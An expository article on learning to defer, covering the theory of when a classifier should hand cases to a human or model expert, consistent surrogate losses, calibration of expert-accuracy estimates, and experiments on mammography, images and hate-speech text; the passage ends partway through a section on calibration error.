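# Learning to defer with and without estimates of an expert's accuracy and loss

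## How a system decides between its own answer and an expert's

Learning to defer is the part of machine learning that deals with systems which answer some cases themselves and pass the others on. The recipient may be a person, such as a doctor or a content moderator, or a larger and more expensive model. An older, related idea is classification with a reject option, which C. Chow worked out in papers of 1957 and 1970. There, a classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) credits the modern version to two papers, of 2018 and 2020, which include the recipient in the calculation. The recipient also makes mistakes, more of them on some cases than on others, so the decision to defer depends on whether the recipient would do better,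 not only on how unsure the system is.

In breast-cancer screening, for example, a radiologist reads each mammogram and either clears it or marks it as suspicious. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used records from the German screening programme to simulate a different arrangement, in which a neural network scores each mammogram first. The network decides the cases with very high or very low scores and refers the uncertain ones to the radiologist.

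At two screening sites whose data were not used to train the network, radiologists caught 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The network alone did worse on both measures, at 84.6% and 91.3%. Combining the two raised the share of cancers caught by 2.6 percentage points over radiologists alone, and the share of healthy women cleared by 1.0 point. The network correctly cleared 63.0% of the exams without a radiologist. These gains are simulated and assume that radiologists would accept the network's confident predictions. The data also contain only cancers that screening had found, and Vara, which funded the study, helped develop the network.

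Average accuracy does not settle who should read a given scan, because a reader who is weaker on average can still be stronger on a recognisable subset of cases. The network was the better reader on the mammograms it kept. Sometimes the subsets match medical categories. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), a study of liver scans, radiologists did better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model did better on early fibrosis. The model is also not always weaker overall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The system caught 54.1% of cancers against the reader's 43.7%, but correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). The women were followed for 39 months,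 so the count included cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which probably explains much of the difference from the German figures.

### Terms and notation

The system receives an input x, here the mammogram and any other data given to the software, and has to answer a question whose true answer is Y. Either the system's own model answers, or the case goes to an expert, a person or second model whose answer is M. A function called the rejector, r(x), chooses between them. The model answers when r(x) = 0, and the expert answers when r(x) = 1.

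The decision depends mainly on two probabilities. The model's conditional accuracy, a(x), is the probability that the model's own answer is right given the input. The expert's conditional accuracy, e(x), is P(M = Y | X = x), the probability that the expert is right given the same input. Both are conditioned only on the system's input, but experts often have more information. A radiologist, for example, may have the patient's earlier scans. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that this extra knowledge can let an expert beat even the best possible model. Because the system doesn't have that knowledge, e(x) is an average over cases that the expert may be able to tell apart. Two mammograms that look identical to the software have the same e(x), even if the radiologist would be sure of one and guessing at the other.

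An expert label is a particular expert's recorded answer for a particular example. Comparing it with the true label, which is the correct answer, shows whether the expert was right. In the German data, the expert labels are the radiologists' original verdicts. The true labels come from biopsies for the cancers and from clean follow-up at least two years later for the healthy women.

Then there are costs. Expert loss is the cost of using an expert's answer on a case: the cost of its error, if any, plus any fee. The fee is the fixed price of consulting the expert, in the same units as the cost of an error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the pieces together in one expected loss for the whole system:

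L = E[ (model's loss) · 1{r(x) = 0} + (expert loss) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The task is to make L as small as possible.

### The best rule

Take one input x. Suppose for now that every error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and the expert charges no fee. If the model answers, the expected loss is the probability that it is wrong, 1 − a(x). If the expert answers, the expected loss is 1 − e(x). Deferring is therefore the better choice when

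e(x) > a(x)

and at equality the two choices are equally good. The system's total error is just the average, over all inputs, of the error at each one, and the rejector can choose separately at every input. A rule that takes the smaller error everywhere therefore has the smallest total, and no rule that sees only x can beat it.

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for a model that is free to give any answer. Such a model should choose the most probable label, so a(x) is the largest of the probabilities P(Y = y | X = x). *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that is already trained and stays fixed, so a(x) is the probability that its answer is right. The comparison is the same in both cases. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that it extends to several experts, where the system should follow whoever is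 most likely to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) takes it as the starting point for experts who change over time.

The rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's, so it sets no fixed threshold on the model's confidence. A model that is 55% likely to be right should keep the case if the expert is only 50% likely to be right, while a model that is 97% likely to be right should defer if the expert is 99% likely to be right.

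If consulting the expert carries a fee c, the system should defer only when e(x) − a(x) > c. With c = 0.05, the fee is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, and the expert has to be more than five percentage points more reliable than the system. Often the limit is the expert's time rather than money. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of cases the expert can take produces the same decisions as some fee. A clinic whose radiologists have time for a fifth of its scans would rank the scans by e(x) − a(x) and send the radiologists the top fifth, stopping early if the difference fell below zero.

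So far we have assumed that all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares software with an emergency physician on chest X-rays, points out that a missed collapsed lung does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. When some errors are worse than others, the system should choose the action with the lowest expected loss given x. For a fixed model, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) show in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that this means deferring when it reduces the expected loss by at least the fee for deferring.

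An invented example shows how much this can differ from comparing accuracies. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 20 and a needless recall has a loss of 1. One mammogram has a 10% probability of cancer. On mammograms like it, the radiologist would catch 90% of the cancers and clear 85% of the healthy women.

| Action | Chance of being right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model clears the patient | 90% | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 |
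| Model recalls the patient | 10% | 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Radiologist decides | 85.5% | 0.10 × 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 0.15 × 1 = 0.335, plus the fee |

Clearing the patient is the action most likely to be right, but it also has the highest expected loss. The radiologist should read the scan if the fee is below 0.565. Above that, the model has a lower expected loss if it recalls the patient itself, although recalling will be wrong nine times in ten. Calculating the radiologist's expected loss required a separate error rate for each kind of error, so the overall accuracy e(x) = 85.5% would not have been enough. In general, e(x) is enough when all errors carry the same loss. Otherwise, the system needs to know which mistakes the expert makes.

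Chow's reject option is a special case of the same scheme, in which the expected loss of passing a case on is a constant c for every input. The model therefore answers when it is at least 1 − c sure and declines otherwise. Leibig and colleagues' network is close to this. It refers mammograms according to its own score, and the team used the radiologists' record only to pick the two cut-offs. Such a rule does not estimate how the radiologist would do on the scan at hand. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, leaving out this estimate does not worsen the results if the expert is equally accurate on every input or, more generally, if sorting the inputs by a(x) gives the same order as sorting them by a(x) − e(x).

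### What a misjudgement costs

In practice nobody knows a(x) and e(x) exactly, so a system has to use estimates, â(x) and ê(x). It defers when ê(x) is larger than â(x). The excess error of this rule is its error minus the error of the best rule based on the true values.

Suppose that the model is fixed, every error has a loss of 1 and there is no fee. If the system makes the wrong choice at x, it uses the less accurate of the two answers, which raises its expected error by the gap in accuracy, |e(x) − a(x)|. A right choice adds no excess error, however bad the estimates were. The excess error is therefore the average of |e(x) − a(x)| over all inputs, counting zero wherever the choice was right. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove the corresponding result with a fee.

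From here it takes a few lines to connect excess error with the quality of the estimates. Say the system defers at some x where the model would have been the better choice. Then a(x) is greater than e(x), but ê(x) came out at least as large as â(x). Split the true gap into three parts:

a − e = (a − â) + (â − ê) + (ê − e)

The middle part is zero or negative, because the system deferred. The gap can therefore be no larger than the other two parts together, which are the error in the estimate of a and the error in the estimate of e. When the system wrongly keeps a case, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Averaging over all inputs gives

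excess error ≤ average of |ê(x) − e(x)| + average of |â(x) − a(x)|

Montreuil and colleagues use this step in a longer proof for several experts, where they also penalize the model for picking the wrong label. A known fee changes nothing because it enters the true and estimated comparisons in the same way.

The bound guarantees that decent estimates lead to decent decisions, but it is pessimistic because it counts every estimation error, and only errors that reverse the comparison do harm. Suppose that at some input the expert is right 95% of the time and the model 80%. If the expert's accuracy is estimated at 82%, the estimate is off by 13 points, but the system still defers and loses no accuracy. If the estimate is 79%, the system uses the model's answer and loses 15 points of accuracy. When the two are nearly level, say 81% and 80%, reversals will be common, but each loses only one point.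 If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the comparison is still correct, but the bound counts both errors.

An estimate of a(x) that was accurate during testing can also become inaccurate later. When the British screening services ran Google's system at 12 sites, the mammograms differed from the earlier ones, and the software needed new cut-offs.

A system can also learn the difference e(x) − a(x) directly, without estimating the two terms separately. Each example with both a true label and an expert label gets a score of +1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The average score at x is e(x) − a(x), so a function fitted to the scores estimates the difference that the decision depends on. Jitkrittum and colleagues bound this method's excess error using two terms. One reflects how poorly the chosen family of functions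 can represent the true difference, and the other shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the family is finite and contains the true difference, halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many examples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real problems may well need fewer.

### An example with two groups

Two groups of inputs, A and B, are equally common. The model is right 80% of the time on both. The expert is right 95% of the time on group A and 55% on group B, which averages to 75%.

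A system given e(x) sends group A to the expert and answers group B itself, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%. A system given only the expert's average accuracy never defers, because that average is 75% and its own is 80%. Its overall accuracy is therefore 80%.

The lost 7.5 points all come from group A, which makes up half the inputs and where the wrong decision lowers accuracy by 15 points. The system's estimate of the expert is equally far off in group B, at 75% instead of 55%, but the comparison still leads to the right decision there. The bound in the previous section allows up to 20 points of excess error, because the estimate of e(x) is off by 20 points in both groups.

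The model's confidence is 80% on every case, so a rule based on confidence cannot separate group A from group B. Deferring half of the cases regardless of group would lower accuracy to 77.5%. If the system knows e(x) and pays a fee of 0.05 per consultation, its net gain over never deferring is 5 points. At a fee of 0.15, the gain is zero.

The system needs to learn only that the expert's accuracy is above 80% on group A and below 80% on group B, not the exact values. With twenty expert labels in each group and the true labels for the same inputs, it would place group A on the correct side of 80% about 98% of the time and group B more than 99% of the time, for an expected accuracy of 87.3%. Identifying the groups is the hard part and takes most of the work in learning to defer, because real inputs are not marked as A or B.

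Jitkrittum and colleagues produced a similar situation with photographs. Their model was a small network trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The expert was a larger network trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, deferring whenever the small network had low confidence worked about as well as comparing the two networks' confidence. When the team cut the share to 4% and then to 2%, the expert became a dog specialist. The low-confidence rule still sent it pictures of other things, and the comparison rule did clearly better.

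That comparison rule is impractical because it consults the expert on every picture before deciding whether to defer. So the team also trained small predictors to estimate, from the first network's output alone, whether deferring will help. These kept some of the advantage, especially when the system deferred only a few pictures. But when the expert's training included 8% of the other pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and one of the predictors fitted its training data well but failed on new pictures.

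### Calibration and surrogate losses

Estimates of e(x) are usually forecasts, and a forecast is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, the event happens in a share p. In Verma and Nalisnick's version, if the system gives the expert a 70% chance of being correct, the expert should be correct in about 70 out of 100 such cases. Calibration alone is not enough, because the forecast should also be higher for inputs on which the expert is more likely to be correct. In the two-group example, a forecast of 75% for every input is perfectly calibrated but leads to the worse of the two systems.

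The other term, surrogate loss, means a smooth training objective used in place of the number of errors. Training would ideally minimise that number directly, but a small change in a rejector's parameters usually changes no decision, so the count stays flat and then jumps, and an optimiser has no slope to follow. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, gives the best possible deferral decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's paper is best known for supplying a consistent surrogate loss.

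### Forms of information about an expert

What a system can do depends on what its builders have learned about the expert. This knowledge usually takes one of the following forms, from most to least informative.

- The function e(x) itself. Outside simulations nobody has it. Researchers who invent an expert can compute it, as Montreuil and colleagues did in synthetic tests where they wanted to know the best possible decision in advance.

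- An expert label on every training example. Each example then carries an input, a true label and the expert's answer, and the system can learn where the expert tends to be right. Mozannar and Sontag call this a reasonable assumption. Sometimes it is: two radiologists read every mammogram in the German programme, so their answers were already on file. Montreuil and colleagues list the same assumption among the limitations of their own method.

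- Expert labels on some examples. Experts cost money, and in many workplaces they only ever see part of the caseload. The risk is that the cases with labels differ from those without, in which event an estimate of e(x) that fits the labelled cases may be wrong for the others.

- Accuracy by class, meaning how often the expert is right for each possible true answer. Medicine reports this routinely under the names sensitivity and specificity. It gives an estimate of e(x) if one assumes that the expert's accuracy depends on the true class and on nothing else about the case: multiply the probability of each class at x by the expert's accuracy on that class, and add. For a mammogram with a 10% chance of cancer, the German radiologists' figures give 0.10 × 87.2% + 0.90 × 93.4% = 92.8%. The assumption is a strong one, since some tumours are much harder to see than others.

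- Overall accuracy, a single number, which in the two-group example was worth nothing. It may not even be the right number for the place where the system will run. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) puts the average accuracy of mammography software at about 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the range one should expect in a new setting runs from 0.73 to 0.96. The review warns against carrying the average over to a new programme without a local check. The warning matters here whenever the expert is itself a piece of software.

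- Nothing until the system asks. There are no past answers, and each deferral reveals how the expert handles that one case. The system has to spend some deferrals on finding out what the expert is good at. If it began in the two-group example by assuming that the expert was right 75% of the time, it would keep every case and never see the answers on group A that would have changed its mind.

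## Training with an expert's answer on every example

In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a classifier and a rejector together when every training example has an expert label, and many later methods build on their work. They were responding to two earlier approaches that use the expert's record in different ways.

### Two earlier approaches

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, gave learning to defer its name. Their network produces two outputs for each input, a forecast of the answer and a probability π of deferring. Training minimises

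(1 − π) · (model's log loss) + π · (expert's log loss)

The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. It is near zero when a confident forecast is right and very large when it is wrong. Where the expert has the lower log loss, a larger π reduces the total loss, so the network learns to defer there.

Computing the expert's log loss requires a probability from the expert, but a radiologist's file usually contains only a label such as "suspicious" or "clear". Mozannar and Sontag raised two further objections. First, Madras and colleagues had suggested keeping the deferral output from influencing the classifier during training, so that the classifier would stay a good predictor by itself, but this also stops the classifier from adapting to the expert. Second, the objective is not consistent, at least in the version that Mozannar and Sontag analysed,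 which replaces the expert's log loss with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Even with unlimited data, a system trained with that version defers when the entropy of the class probabilities, which is the log loss of the best possible forecast, is at least as large as the expert's chance of being wrong.

Because entropy and error are different quantities, a system that compares the model's entropy with an expert's expected loss can defer to an expert who is wrong more often than the model. For example, if the model's probabilities for two classes are 90% and 10%, it is wrong 10% of the time, but the entropy is 0.325. An expert who is wrong 30% of the time has a lower expected loss, 0.30, so the system defers and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

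In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. For each photograph, they separately predicted how likely the algorithm and the doctors were to err. They ranked the photographs by the difference and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was greatest. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of photographs and the algorithm alone on 4%, while the best division between them had an error rate of about 3.5%. Some of the gain came because each photograph given to the algorithm freed a doctor to give another one an extra reading.

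Mozannar and Sontag reduced this approach to a recipe that they call the confidence method:

1. Train a classifier on the true labels, ignoring the expert.
2. Train a second model to predict whether the expert's answer matches the true label.
3. On a new case, compare the two models' confidence and use whichever answer has the higher figure.

The two confidence figures are the estimates â(x) and ê(x) from the previous section. If both are exact, the method follows the best rule, so it is consistent. Its weaknesses appear when data or models are limited.

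### Deferral as an extra class

An ordinary classifier for K classes computes K scores and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, giving positive values that add up to one. Mozannar and Sontag add one more output, which stands for deferring. Call the softmax values p_1 to p_K for the classes and p_⊥ for deferral. On an example with true label y and expert answer m, the loss is

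loss = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

When the expert was wrong, the second term is zero, leaving the usual classification loss, which raises the value of the true class and lowers all the others, including deferral. When the expert was right, training raises both p_y and p_⊥, but the total is fixed, so a larger value for one leaves less for the other. After training, the system defers if p_⊥ is at least as large as every class value. Otherwise it answers with the class that has the largest value.

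A short calculation shows that this gives the right decisions. Fix an input x and let η_k be the probability of class k given x. Averaged over the true label and the expert's answer, the loss is

−Σ_k η_k log p_k − e(x) log p_⊥

The task is to choose the p values that minimise this sum, subject to their adding up to one. Setting the derivatives equal to a common multiplier λ gives η_k / p_k = λ for each class and e(x) / p_⊥ = λ for deferral. Every p is therefore proportional to its own weight. The class weights η_k add up to 1 and the deferral weight is e(x), so λ = 1 + e(x) and

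p_k = η_k / (1 + e(x))    and    p_⊥ = e(x) / (1 + e(x))

All the values share a denominator, so their order depends only on their numerators. The system defers exactly when e(x) is at least as large as the largest η_k. For a classifier free to give any answer, the largest η_k is a(x), so this is the best rule from the previous section.

For example, suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The weights add up to 1.8, so the top class gets 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.33 and deferral gets 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, and the system defers. If the expert were right only half the time, the weights would add up to 1.5. The top class would get 0.40 and deferral 0.33, so the system would predict the top class.

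The method learns from whether the expert was right on each training example, recorded by the indicator 1{m = y}. It doesn't need the expert's confidence or which wrong answer the expert gave, and it never fits a separate estimate of e(x). At the minimum of the loss, however, p_⊥ depends on e(x), so one can solve for e(x) from p_⊥. In trained networks the result can exceed 1, a problem the next section discusses.

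The same construction covers fees for consulting the expert and errors with unequal costs. Each of the K + 1 actions has a cost on each example, and the loss weights the action's −log p by the highest cost on that example minus the action's own cost. When the only cost is 1 per error, this reduces to the loss above. With a fee of 0.05, the weight on deferral when the expert is right drops from 1 to 0.95. When the expert is wrong, the true class gets a weight of 1.05 and each wrong class gets 0.05, because a wrong answer from the model costs 0.05 less than paying for a wrong answer from the expert.

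Mozannar and Sontag also introduced an adjustable weight, α, which multiplies the term −log p_y on examples that the expert got right. At α = 1 nothing changes. At α = 0 the classifier learns only from the examples the expert got wrong. The loss is then no longer consistent, because the weight for class k becomes the probability that the true class is k and the expert is wrong. If the expert is right 60% of the time, deferral has a weight of 0.6 and the classes share the remaining 0.4, so the system defers even if the classifier could have been right 99% of the time.

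### Why separate training can fail

Both the confidence method and the softmax loss lead to the best rule when the classifier can represent any function. In that case the classifier should give the most probable answer at every input, whether or not the system will use it, so training it without regard to the expert does not make the system worse. A limited classifier has to make errors on some inputs, ideally those the expert will answer.

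Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two populations. The expert classifies the larger one perfectly. In one part of it, the boundary between the classes is complicated and curved, and in another part, the classes can't be separated without information that only the expert has. In the smaller population, a straight line separates the classes well. The classifier and the rejector can each draw only one straight boundary.

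The confidence method trains its classifier on both populations. The resulting line is a compromise, pulled towards a majority that no line could fit, and it probably doesn't separate the classes properly in either population. The rejector may still learn to send the majority to the expert, but by then the classifier is fixed, and it is poor on the minority too. Joint training can fit the classifier's line to the minority and use the rejector's line to divide the populations. In an invented example, the majority makes up 60% of cases, and the rejector sends exactly those cases to an expert who is always right on them. If the classifier is right on 70% of the minority after separate training and 95% after joint training, the whole system is right 88% of the time with separate training and 98% with joint training.

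More data would not close this gap. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) compares joint training with staged training, assuming that both have unlimited data and find their optimum. For any family of classifiers, there is some problem on which staged training does worse than joint training by at least 1/d, where d is the family's VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way). Linear classifiers in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 11, so their worst-case gap is at least nine percentage points. Richer families have a higher VC dimension and therefore a smaller guaranteed gap, so the problem should matter less for a large neural network than for a linear model.

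Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea on synthetic data with that kind of linear model. In each of 200 trials, they generated two populations in ten dimensions, with random proportions, means and variances, and gave the expert the best rule for one of them. With α = 0, their method beat the confidence method by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also came within the margin of error of a system that was given each training example's population.

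That win came from a value of α for which the loss is not consistent. With α at 0.5 or 1, the method only matched the confidence method, because the linear classifier was still being fitted to examples that the expert already handled. Joint training was evidently not enough; the classifier also had to stop using its limited capacity on the expert's cases, which the original loss does not allow.

### Tests on images and text

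The larger experiments used neural networks and simulated experts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the expert was perfect on the first k classes and guessed at random on the others. The results below are for k = 5, α = 1 and only 2,000 training images.

| | Softmax loss | Confidence method |
|---|---|---|
| System accuracy | 70.12% | 62.33% |
| Share of images the model answered | 35.87% | 72.93% |
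| Model's accuracy on those images | 71.51% | 59% |
| Expert's accuracy on the rest | 69.3% | 71.3% |

The last row follows from the other three. The expert did about equally well under both methods, so the difference comes from how many images the weak classifier kept. Under the confidence method, it kept nearly three quarters of them and got four in ten of those wrong. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to the confidence method having to train two networks on little data. Overconfidence may have contributed too, since networks that memorise a small training set tend to assign too high a probability to their predictions on new images.

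There was no penalty for deferring in the experiment. The softmax method was 7.8 points more accurate than the confidence method, but it deferred on an extra 37% of the images. If both systems had kept the same decisions, a penalty above about a fifth of an error per deferral would have erased that advantage. With all 50,000 training images, the two methods deferred almost equally often, and the softmax method's lead shrank to 0.9 points (93.40% against 92.52%). For experts who knew eight or nine of the ten classes, the confidence method was slightly more accurate.

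The approach of Madras and colleagues did badly here. For every k below 8 it hardly ever deferred, and the system's accuracy stayed at the classifier's own 90.4%. As the classifier memorised the training images, its loss on them fell towards zero while the expert's did not, so keeping every case seemed to give a lower loss than deferring. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the simulated expert gave only labels and Mozannar and Sontag had to invent the probabilities that the older method needs.

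The chest X-ray experiments used a simulated radiologist who was more accurate when the image showed a support device, such as a tube. The softmax method, with α tuned for each task, did better than the confidence method for almost every simulated expert. The confidence method in turn beat a rule that used only the classifier's confidence, except when the radiologist was equally accurate on all images, where the two tied.

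The difference was small in a test on 24,783 tweets. The task was to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the simulated expert's accuracy depended on whether the tweet was in African-American English. The table's last column gives the result for a system that knew the expert's true accuracy in each group.

| Simulated expert | Expert alone | Softmax loss | Confidence method | Expert's accuracy known |
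|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both | 89.76% | 93.36% | 93.22% | 93.57% |
| Weaker on African-American English | 84.28% | 92.91% | 92.42% | 93.22% |
| Weaker on other tweets | 80.40% | 90.42% | 90.60% | 91.09% |

The classifier alone was right 88.26% of the time, so deferral clearly helped, but the choice of training method hardly mattered. Both methods came within one percentage point of the system that was given e(x), so joint training could add very little. The expert's strengths depended on a single feature of the text, which a separate model could apparently learn well enough.

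Systems with similar accuracy could still treat the two groups differently. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. With the expert who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 0.29 for the softmax system and 0.45 for the confidence system, both larger than the gap for the expert alone (0.03) or the classifier alone (0.23). With the expert who was less accurate on other tweets, the softmax system had the larger gap, 0.23 compared with 0.15 for the confidence system, so neither method is reliably fairer.

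### How many expert labels it takes

Mozannar and Sontag also bounded the error of a classifier and rejector learned from n examples, for questions with two possible answers. In simplified form:

error of the learned pair ≤ error of the best pair + C_n(classifiers) + C_n(rejectors) + C_{n·P(M ≠ Y)/2}(rejectors) + two smaller terms

"Best pair" means the best within the chosen families. C_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random labels on n examples. It is large for flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

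The third complexity term is unusual because its sample size depends on how many mistakes the expert makes. An expert who is 95% accurate is expected to make 100 mistakes in 2,000 labels. The bound uses half that number, 50, in case the sample contains fewer than expected. A complexity computed on 50 examples is about 6.3 times as large as one computed on 2,000. Good experts therefore seem hard to learn from, because their labels include few examples of where they fail.

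This is partly true, but the bound exaggerates it. The proof multiplies the third complexity by the share of examples that the expert got wrong, here about 0.05, and then replaces that share with 1 in the last step. Keeping the share would make the term about a third as large as the ordinary rejector term, instead of six times as large. Failing to find this expert's mistakes would also do little harm, since a system that deferred every case would be wrong only 5% of the time.

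The bound applies to a procedure that directly minimises the number of training errors, which is computationally infeasible for most model families. It does not cover the softmax loss that people minimise in practice. It also assumes an expert label on every example. When the team had expert labels for only some images, they predicted the missing ones, a technique that a later section describes.

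### Realizable consistency

Consistency, as defined so far, is a guarantee about unrestricted models, so it does not help in the two-population example, where the classifier is limited to straight-line boundaries. Mozannar and Sontag therefore discussed a second property, realizable consistency, which applies when some classifier and rejector within the chosen family together make no errors. A surrogate loss has this property if minimising it within that family always produces such an error-free pair.

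In their 2020 paper, Mozannar and Sontag proved that the mixture objective derived from Madras and colleagues has this property, even though it is not consistent in the ordinary sense. Their own softmax loss is consistent in the ordinary sense but lacks the property. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), which they wrote with others, proves that the property fails using an example with four regions of inputs. The expert is right in only one region, and a model in the family can classify the other three perfectly. A system that defers in the expert's region and answers elsewhere makes no errors, but the solution that minimizes the softmax loss does make errors.

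The cause is the loss on examples the expert gets right, which is −log p_y − log p_⊥. Because p_y and p_⊥ sum to at most one, this loss is never below 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and it reaches that minimum only when both equal one half. Training therefore keeps raising the score of the true class even where the expert already answers correctly. An unrestricted network can do this without affecting other inputs, but in a restricted model family it can worsen classification elsewhere. Setting α = 0 crudely removes the conflict by dropping the −log p_y term, which probably explains why it did so well on the synthetic data.

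*Who Should Predict?* proposed a better remedy. On examples where the expert was right, up to a constant factor, the new loss is

−log(p_y + p_⊥)

This goes to zero if the network puts all its weight on the true class, on deferral, or on any mixture of the two, so the network can learn whichever is easiest to represent. The 2023 paper proved realizable consistency for this loss but left open whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that it is, if the cost of deferring is just the expert's error.

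For other costs, such as an error plus a fee, the same three researchers showed that a different loss has both properties. If c is the cost of deferring on the example, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their loss can be written as

(1 − p_y − p_⊥) + c · p_⊥

The expression in brackets is the total weight on wrong classes, so the full loss is the expected cost of a system that picks its action at random, using the softmax values as probabilities. Putting all the weight on the lowest-cost action minimises it. Unlike the 2020 loss, it is not convex in the scores, so its minimum may be harder to find.

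On real data, the new losses made little difference to accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, the softmax loss reached 91.60% on the hate-speech data and the best of the new losses reached 92.20%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 over three runs. Verma and Nalisnick's loss, which also lacks realizable consistency, reached 92.18%. On a set of CIFAR-10 images with human annotations, the softmax loss reached 96.27% and the best new loss 96.80%. The guarantee of realizable consistency applies only when a system with no errors is possible, which real problems seldom allow.

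Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the repaired losses to several experts, and to systems where the classifier is already trained and only the deferral rule remains to be learned. When such a system has more than two candidates, the guarantee of realizable consistency assumes that at most one of them is right on any given case, a condition that competent experts are unlikely to meet. On synthetic data where an error-free linear system existed, only the new losses came close to 100% accuracy. On four standard image collections they roughly matched the older losses, and Mao and colleagues claim no more than that for data of this kind.

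The systems did differ in how often they deferred. On photographs of house numbers, the system trained with the new loss answered 27% of cases itself, against 65% and 79% for two older losses, and was at most 0.3 points more accurate. Training did not penalize deferral. If each deferral had counted as one hundredth of an error, both older systems would have scored better than the new one.

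## Turning deferral scores into probabilities

The softmax loss of Mozannar and Sontag trains a system to defer when the deferral score is at least as large as every class score. That comparison only requires the scores to be in the right order. If the price of consulting the expert changes after training, the order is no longer enough, because the decision then depends on how much better the expert is than the classifier.

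Suppose that on some input the expert is right 95% of the time and the model 80%. At the minimum of the softmax loss, each score is the corresponding probability divided by 1 + e(x), where e(x) is the expert's accuracy, so the divisor here is 1.95. Deferral gets 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.487 and the top class gets 0.80 / 1.95 = 0.410, so the system rightly defers. If the expert then starts charging a fee of 0.10, subtracting it from the raw deferral score leaves 0.387, which is below 0.410, so the system wrongly keeps the case. The fee should instead be subtracted from the expert's probability, which gives 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. This is still above the model's 0.80, so each such case the system keeps adds 0.05 to its expected loss.

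Dividing by 1.95 shrank the expert's lead from 0.15 to 0.077 but left the fee at 0.10. On the raw scale, the right amount to subtract is 0.10 / 1.95 = 0.051. This amount depends on e(x), ranging from 0.10 where the expert is always wrong to 0.05 where the expert is always right, so no single correction works for every input.

A cap on the number of deferrals causes a similar problem, because the system then has to rank cases by e(x) − a(x). Deferring a case with e = 0.95 and a = 0.75 gains 20 percentage points of accuracy, and deferring one with e = 0.50 and a = 0.32 gains 18. But the raw score differences are 0.103 for the first case and 0.120 for the second, so a system that ranked by them would defer the second case first.

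### Recovering e(x) from the softmax score

In theory the raw score can be converted back. If p is the deferral score and p = e(x) / (1 + e(x)), then

e(x) = p / (1 − p)

In the example, p / (1 − p) = 0.487 / 0.513 = 0.95. Dividing the top class score by 1 − p gives 0.80, and we can then subtract any fee. Verma and Nalisnick found that the conversion often fails in trained networks. A softmax score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but p / (1 − p) exceeds 1 whenever p is above one half. A deferral score of 0.6, for example, converts to an expert accuracy of 150%.

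This does not contradict the proof that the loss is consistent, because p never exceeds one half at the exact minimum. Training seldom reaches that minimum, and many other solutions make the same decisions. If the expert is always right and the classifier can only guess between two classes, for example, the correct softmax output is 0.25 for each class and 0.5 for deferral. A network that put 0.98 on deferral would also defer, and Verma and Nalisnick suggest that training may produce solutions of this kind.

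They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on the first five classes and 20% on the other five. The converted score was above 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images (39.4%). The expert's true accuracy was never above 75%, so each of those estimates was more than 25 percentage points too high.

To measure calibration, they used the expected calibration error, the average gap between a forecast and what happens when the system makes that forecast:

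ECE = E[ |P(M = Y | ê(x)) − ê(x)| ]

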